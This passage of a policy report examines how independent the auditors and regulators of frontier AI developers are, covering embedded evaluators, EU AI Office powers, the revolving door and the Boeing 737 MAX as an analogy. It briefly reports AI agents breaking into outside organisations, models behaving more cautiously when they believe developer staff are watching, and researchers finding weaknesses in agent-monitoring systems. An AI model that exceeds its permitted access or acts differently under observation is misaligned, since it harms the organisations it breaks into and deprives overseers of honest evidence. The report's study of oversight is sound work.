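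Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other clients, so Anthropic's fees may matter less to it than they would to a small specialist. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it a commercial interest in public confidence in the technology.

### OpenAI's four assessors

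OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The details below come from the assessors and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
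|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); later, OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
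| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks, starting in early December; no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings.

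The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Transluce will test at least one such model, and it can report any problem it finds to the committee but not to the public. A developer can use an unreleased model for its own work for months, and some of the worst risks may arise during that time.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. This would apply, for example, if an employee mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to discuss such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

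OpenAI also keeps a list of employees who may speak freely to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

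### The Accord's external auditors

The six companies that signed the Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors or evaluators by 31 December 2026 to assess whether their safety controls work. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks.

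Desai's description of the gap is right, although she runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. OpenAI's agreements show why the gap matters. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. If such agreements are enough, a company can satisfy the pledge with short pilots that give each assessor a small part of the work.

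### Who controls each audit

| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | OpenAI's four assessors | The Accord's auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Each company |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic pays Accenture | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | The company hires the auditor |
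| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic defined a broad role covering safety promises, incidents and alignment | Anthropic and Accenture agreed on testing models and safeguards | OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor | The company and its auditor, within a general pledge to assess safety controls |
| What access does the auditor get? | Similar to an employee's | Less than METR's | Selected models, records and staff | No common standard |
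| Who can redact or delay a report? | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | Anthropic, with more control than it has over METR | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No common standard |
| Who can end the relationship? | Anthropic; no law obliges it to keep METR | Anthropic; no law obliges it to keep them | OpenAI can let a pilot lapse when its term ends | The company, because the pledge is voluntary |

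METR has the strongest position of these auditors at Anthropic because it has broad access and a right to publish. But Anthropic could end the arrangement and look for another evaluator. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, so Amodei's comparison overstates the protection.

A right to redact can also matter more in practice than its wording suggests. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks after Anthropic announced the assessment's terms. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

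This explanation is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a company speeds up its research. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what the missing evidence means.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues against relying on trust in evaluators and says they should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the developers, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Redactions weaken this check even when the company has a good reason for each one.

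Developers had similar control in an earlier exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

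### Dependence without fees

An auditor that refuses fees from AI developers still needs access to their systems, just as regulators do. If an auditor loses OpenAI's goodwill, money from donors cannot make up for the loss.

Developers also give auditors free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. METR needs the tokens to run its tests and does not profit by reselling them, so they are less likely than a fee to tempt its staff. But a developer could still put pressure on METR by withholding them.

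OpenAI normally offers all its assessors direct payment, free credits or both. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that some assessors decline payment and that payment never depends on the result. This rules out paying for a favourable answer, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Transluce takes no fee, but it intends to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, on terms that the two have not settled. Apollo Research has published several joint studies with OpenAI and presumably wants to do more.

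The same OpenAI document includes excerpts from its contracts with assessors. The excerpts define the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract as confidential, and they required OpenAI's written approval for any publication. Under such a contract, an assessor could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to leave out. The 2026 agreements are better on this point, because both Apollo Research and Transluce can describe the conditions they worked under.

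Future business can also include an acquisition. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work because it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's refusal counts in favour of its independence, but the episode shows how much a developer could offer one of its assessors.

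### METR and the Hugging Face investigation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR carried out what it calls a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Its August report has an appendix on its methods, but Cotra notes that METR did not release its prompts or code. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident to the US Senate in September.

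Critics then questioned whether METR was independent enough for the job. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Some critics objected to ties between METR's staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and has long supported work on AI risk. Some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluation groups as too close to the largest developers.

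METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had ended. That timing does not address the family ties that an accounting firm would normally have to consider before accepting a client. Nothing in Curi's account shows that the relationship changed the findings.

The reply about funding is also correct but incomplete. According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to operate without fees from developers. Gyges looks at who funds METR's donors. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, supported the organisation that METR split from. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR's recent funding includes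 $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient Giving had funded that programme.

Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the RAND money for METR but admits having no proof. A donor who owns part of Anthropic has a financial reason to want the company to do well, but the same donor may have funded safety research out of concern about what Anthropic builds. The chain of grants establishes a possible conflict of interest, but not that anyone used the grants to influence METR.

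METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. If so, a rule excluding everyone with a friend or former colleague at a frontier developer would leave few people able to do the work.

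Auditors can also be much smaller than the developers they examine. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. By that standard, a six-person audit team can examine only parts of Anthropic.

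### Working inside the company

Chiodo also warns that auditors who are given a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Wei and colleagues described cultural capture among officials.

However, keeping auditors outside the company has drawbacks. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, whose causes arose much earlier in development. Testing the final version also reveals little about how well a company monitors its own use of a model or how it reacts to warning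 signs. Apollo Research stands to gain from more embedded work, but its argument about timing does not depend on that interest.

Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents can be as useless as none. OpenAI's list of approved employees limits the casual contact he fears, but it also limits conversations in which an employee might reveal something the auditor did not know to ask about.

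Embedding auditors in AI companies also leaves some testing problems unsolved. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models gave more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI developer. The effect was small on average, but an auditor who tests a model from a company account could see slightly better behaviour than an ordinary user would.

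### Assurance levels

Access, independence and scope all affect how much confidence an audit deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

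- AAL-1 was the best existing practice in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider assessment of risk across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
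- AAL-3 would require the auditor to take still less for granted and to examine more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 because its staff have broad access and can look beyond a single model. Apollo Research's pilot has some features of AAL-2, since it covers training, testing and internal use, but its reliance on OpenAI to confirm what employees say brings it closer to AAL-1. Transluce's first pilot belongs at AAL-1 because it reviews a selection of OpenAI's tests on a few models. Goodfire's work hardly fits the definition of an audit because its main purpose is not to verify OpenAI's claims, though it may help the company train safer models. An audit under the Accord could reach AAL-2 or fall below AAL-1,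 depending on whom a company hires and on what terms.

No current audit can rule out that a developer has deceived its auditor. Staff of the auditors METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and so helped design its scale for rating audits. The scale does not favor them, because it puts even the best audits of early 2026 on the lowest level.

Cotra sees a more basic problem with auditing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. She thinks companies' claims about this risk are too vague for auditors to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than certify compliance with weak or unclear promises.

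### Unwelcome findings

Developers do not drop every critical auditor, since METR still has access after criticizing Anthropic. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating research, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

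According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and passages missing from the public report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. The review took account of planned changes to the report that METR expected Anthropic to publish. Anthropic then gave METR more access in October.

METR published two more reports on Anthropic in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. NPR reports that the other report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

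OpenAI has also kept working with METR after criticism. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misaligned behaviour. The following month OpenAI announced its agreement with METR and plans for another test of its monitoring.

These cases show that an auditor can criticise a frontier developer and be invited back. They are weaker evidence about auditors in general, because METR has donors, a public reputation and more experience than most of its rivals, all of which make it harder to drop. Developers also benefit from learning about a vulnerability before an attacker or a misbehaving model exploits it. A developer would have a much stronger reason to look for a different auditor if METR advised against releasing a model that had cost billions of dollars.

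## What AI regulators can find out for themselves

A developer can withdraw the access it gives to an auditor. A regulator with legal powers does not need the developer's permission, but it does need staff who know what to ask for and can interpret what they get. The EU's AI Office has had strong powers since August 2026 but has few specialists. The UK AI Security Institute has more specialists but cannot compel developers to do anything, and in the US, CAISI is short of both money and legal powers.

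### Staff, money and pay

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in about June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, gave these figures in a reply to the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Later counts are similar. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people on 28 July. A *New York Times* article of 27 September put the safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

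The EU's AI Office is growing. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85 staff in early 2025, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* mentions a plan for 53 more, which may overlap with the 38. Critics want a much larger office, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

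Budgets are harder to compare because the published figures cover different periods. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the AI Office's budget at €46.5 million in 2025, compared with the £100 million the UK institute started with. In 2025, the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. ABC News reported in 2026 that CAISI has $10 million a year. If each employee cost $250,000 including overheads, that would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing power.

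Developers have far more money than the AI Office. Christoph estimates that 3% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, which puts its total turnover above €300 billion. At that rate, Alphabet takes in as much as the AI Office's €46.5 million in less than an hour and a half, though most of its revenue comes from advertising.

Public bodies pay much less than AI companies. In 2024 the AI Office advertised for technology specialists at a grade with starting pay of roughly €4,000 a month before allowances. In 2025 the UK institute offered technical staff between about £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and the main US federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Public bodies also compete with one another for staff, and *Transformer*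 found that at least two people had left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025.

Having few frontier developers to oversee partly makes up for having few officials. If six companies need close attention, a regulator with 40 specialists could assign almost seven to each, about the size of the teams that METR has at Anthropic and Apollo Research has at OpenAI.

National authorities are further behind because many member states have been slow to set them up. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives them more time.

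### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's powers increase in steps. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. For these evaluations, it can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. Under Article 93, it can require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

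Detailed access rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what they are testing, so that it cannot prepare the model for the tests. None of the auditors working inside Anthropic or OpenAI has comparable legal rights.

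The same regulation addresses some of the conflicts of interest that affect private auditors. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically exclude an expert, but METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers, so a strict reading could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators.

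The Commission does have other experts to choose from. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 people on 1 June. They serve two-year terms, and most are academics. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest. It called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

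The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for withholding access as for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. If the maximum for obstruction were lower, a developer with a serious violation to hide might find it cheaper to obstruct the investigation. The Commission must show intent or negligence before it can impose a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel it.

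### The AI Office's first investigations

In the same summer that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, but a legal right to request documents is of little use to officials who don't know about an incident.

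On 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He runs a firm that represents providers, so he saw the change from their side.

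*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026). In terms of the enforcement game, the office started with cooperation and became stricter when that did not produce enough information. A captured agency could easily have used the voluntary documents as an excuse not to ask for more.

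The investigation may still fail on legal grounds. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, a developer could refuse questions about some of its riskiest work, and the AI Office would have its strongest powers only after the model was on the market. The Commission takes a broader view of its authority. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was fully in force and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

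The only publicly reported steps so far are requests for information, with no reports of a fine or a compelled evaluation under Article 92. According to Uuk, Voss told a POLITICO podcast that enforcement was not at the level he would like. But four months is a short time for EU enforcement. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

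The AI Office can also get information without going through a developer's management. Employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and officials can interview a developer's staff during an investigation. This information could help a small office decide what to inspect, so it wouldn't have to inspect everything.

### Access by agreement in the United States and Britain

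CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute also relies on voluntary arrangements, including the British government's memorandums of understanding with developers. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024.

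| | What a developer can refuse | What refusal can cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Requests that fall outside the AI Act, such as those covered by its exemption for testing before release | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restrictions on the model |
| CAISI | Any test or type of access | No fine; loss of the government's technical help and goodwill |
| UK AI Security Institute | Any test or type of access | No fine; loss of the institute's technical help and goodwill |

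Developers have a reason to agree to government testing, because government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack. This matters less to a developer that expects a bad result or is in a hurry to release. An agency can also ask for less access to keep a developer's cooperation. If it expects that requesting model weights would end the relationship, it may never ask, and there will be no record of a refusal.

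The US government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which showed that a company in dispute with the government can lose far more than goodwill. CAISI is part of that department but does not control those powers, and threatening to block a model's distribution is a crude way to obtain a test result.

### The revolving door

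Several senior people have moved between developers, auditors and these bodies. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the organisation from which METR later split. He became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024 and has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI.

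These prominent cases show that one person can work for a developer, a regulator and an auditor within a few years, but not how common such moves are.

Findings from other agencies differ on how the prospect of an industry job affects officials' decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be of lower quality. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases. Being tough can show a future employer that a lawyer is skilled. An AI evaluator who finds a serious flaw may likewise become more attractive to developers, whereas an official who decides whether to open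 an investigation has more to gain from leniency.

Recruiting from developers helped the UK institute build a technical team quickly. Few people outside these companies have trained a frontier model, and a public body that trained its own specialists from scratch would wait years. Defenders of such hiring go too far when they argue that there is no other quick source of expertise, since the AI Office's scientific panel consists mostly of academics. Academics can design tests and judge evidence, but they are less likely to know how a developer's internal systems work or where its records are.

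Hiring former employees of AI developers is less risky than letting officials leave for companies they have just overseen. A former employee may still sympathise with old colleagues, but an official who hopes for a job at a company has something to gain from decisions that favour it.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A public body that lacks specialists can also let a company's own engineers do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed employees of aircraft makers to certify parts of their companies' designs on its behalf, which lets FAA engineers concentrate on new and critical features. Until 2009 the FAA appointed the Boeing engineers who did this work, and they reported to the FAA. Under a new system, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. During the certification of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing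 employees working in this system.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low speeds. The new version could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor.

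Meanwhile the FAA was handing over more of the work to Boeing. It initially delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a June 2020 timeline from the Transportation Department's inspector general.

Boeing also obtained the agreement of the FAA group responsible for pilot training to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The group did not know how much Boeing had expanded the software. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. (A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.)

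On 29 October 2018, MCAS responded to a false sensor reading and repeatedly forced down the nose of a Lion Air jet, which crashed and killed 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

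The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the MCAS software, and had been too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Boeing had given information about the software in fragments to separate groups within the agency, so nobody there could easily see the combined effect of the changes. The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf.

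The September 2020 final report by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff gave more evidence of that pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure in this work. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request on other safety questions.

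A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reached a more favourable conclusion in January 2020. It judged the delegation system effective and found that the FAA had followed its procedures. Both conclusions can be true, because an agency can follow every procedure and still know too little to notice that a design has become dangerous.

Delegation weakened the FAA's ability to check Boeing's designs in two ways. Once Boeing's engineers were reviewing a plan, they also received later changes to the design, and the FAA saw only the changes that someone at Boeing thought were important enough to pass on. The FAA's engineers also reviewed fewer designs in detail, so they had less practice at recognising bad ones. This made further delegation look more sensible, since the expertise was increasingly at Boeing.

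The case comes close to regulatory capture as Wei and colleagues define it. Leaving MCAS out of the manual was an official decision that harmed the public, and Boeing's admission links that decision to the company's influence. The admission is also evidence of intent, which most allegations of capture lack. But the FAA group acted on false information, so the case does not show that the group's members favoured Boeing.

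### How far the Boeing comparison applies to AI

Like the FAA, AI regulators depend on company engineers and have difficulty following changes to a product. A developer can alter a model's tools or safeguards after an evaluator has tested it, much as Boeing altered MCAS. An evaluator who sees only separate pieces of evidence may also miss how they fit together.

The comparison with the FAA is weaker on legal power. An airline cannot fly passengers on a new aircraft type until the FAA certifies it, so the FAA could have withheld certification until it understood MCAS. Neither the AI Act nor US federal law requires a comparable certificate for a frontier model. The FAA also had detailed standards and decades of accident records, and it delegated work it had once done itself. AI regulators are still building that capacity, so they have less expertise to lose by delegating, but they also know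 less that would help them supervise the delegated work.

Foreign regulators provided a check on the FAA that could also be useful in AI. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and European regulators followed the next day, before the FAA grounded it on 13 March. European regulators also reviewed the aircraft themselves before allowing it back into service. The AI Office, CAISI and the UK institute could test one another's conclusions in the same way, but only if each gets enough access to reach its own.

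### Does small size cause capture?

The FAA had about 45,000 employees, most of them in air traffic control, but its size did not protect it from capture. The Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 oil spill, had about 1,700. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that 19 employees in one of its royalty programmes, about a third of the programme's staff, had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. The agency's size did not prevent close ties between its staff and the industry, though the gifts do not prove that policy changed.

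Some very small bodies have been independent. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, has about 40 employees, roughly as many as the AI Office's safety unit. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the board blamed BP's cost-cutting and criticised the federal workplace safety agency for failing to inspect the plant properly. The board can subpoena evidence and does not need BP's approval to publish.

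The UK institute has also published findings that developers would not have publicised themselves. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 stated that testers had found universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a model's safeguards, in every system they tested. CAISI's critical 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek is weaker evidence of independence, because it suited both American developers and the US government.

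These cases contradict the claim that small size is enough to cause capture. They are not a random sample, so they cannot show whether small agencies are captured more often than large ones. Size still limits how much an agency can check. If one evaluation takes six people four months, as Apollo Research's pilot does, 40 specialists doing nothing else could complete about 18 a year. An office with that capacity has to accept most of what developers report and choose carefully what to verify. The Chemical Safety Board can work with 40 people because it investigates only a few accidents and can demand the evidence. The AI Office now has similar rights over models on the market, and hiring more specialists would help it use those rights. More staff at CAISI or the UK institute would not prevent a developer from refusing the most important test.

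## Who writes AI standards, codes and rules

Even a regulator with good staff and strong powers can enforce only what the rules require, and the AI Act leaves much of what it requires undefined. Article 9, for example, requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Private standards bodies fill in such details for high-risk systems by writing harmonised standards, and independent experts did so for general-purpose models in the Code of Practice. Companies took part in both processes, and campaigners believe they used their involvement to weaken the rules.

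### How a standard acquires legal force

The process starts when the Commission sends a request to a European standards organisation. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. It passed over a third organisation, ETSI. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying in Brussels, reports that this was because the Commission thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI.

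National bodies appoint experts to a joint committee called JTC 21, whose working groups write the drafts by consensus. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote. A second vote, the Formal Vote, normally follows before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

A published standard gains legal effect only once the Commission has checked that it satisfies the AI Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 then gives a high-risk system that follows the standard a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to prove compliance some other way.

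EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to get this far. The table combines dates from the Commission, Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, amended in 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21 | A dispute delayed the start by more than a year |
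| Public enquiry | National bodies and commenters | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | Commission | In force from 14 October 2026 |

EN 18286 is part of a suite of standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers how a company organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that the company's AI system is accurate or unbiased. Other standards cover accuracy and bias, and JTC 21 has been slower to finish them.

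JTC 21 fell so far behind that CEN and CENELEC allowed shortcuts in October 2025. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard can skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry goes well, but comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described the use of small drafting groups of already active experts as another shortcut in *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Both measures save time but disadvantage people who joined late or could attend only some meetings.

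The European Commission is the main check on the drafters. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without voting or drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission gave these figures to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, and added that its own staff would assess the finished standards. It had used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards in other fields, but using the firm for the AI standards would have been awkward because it has people in JTC 21.

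The Commission can reject a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. Article 41 lets it issue "common specifications" instead. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that two researchers, Yeung and Shaw, favour that route for politically contested standards. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to issue common specifications. Rejecting a standard also becomes harder as deadlines approach, because a rejection would leave companies with nothing to follow when their duties begin.

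### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people others had named and a few from other online profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies. It also examined the national committees that publish their membership.

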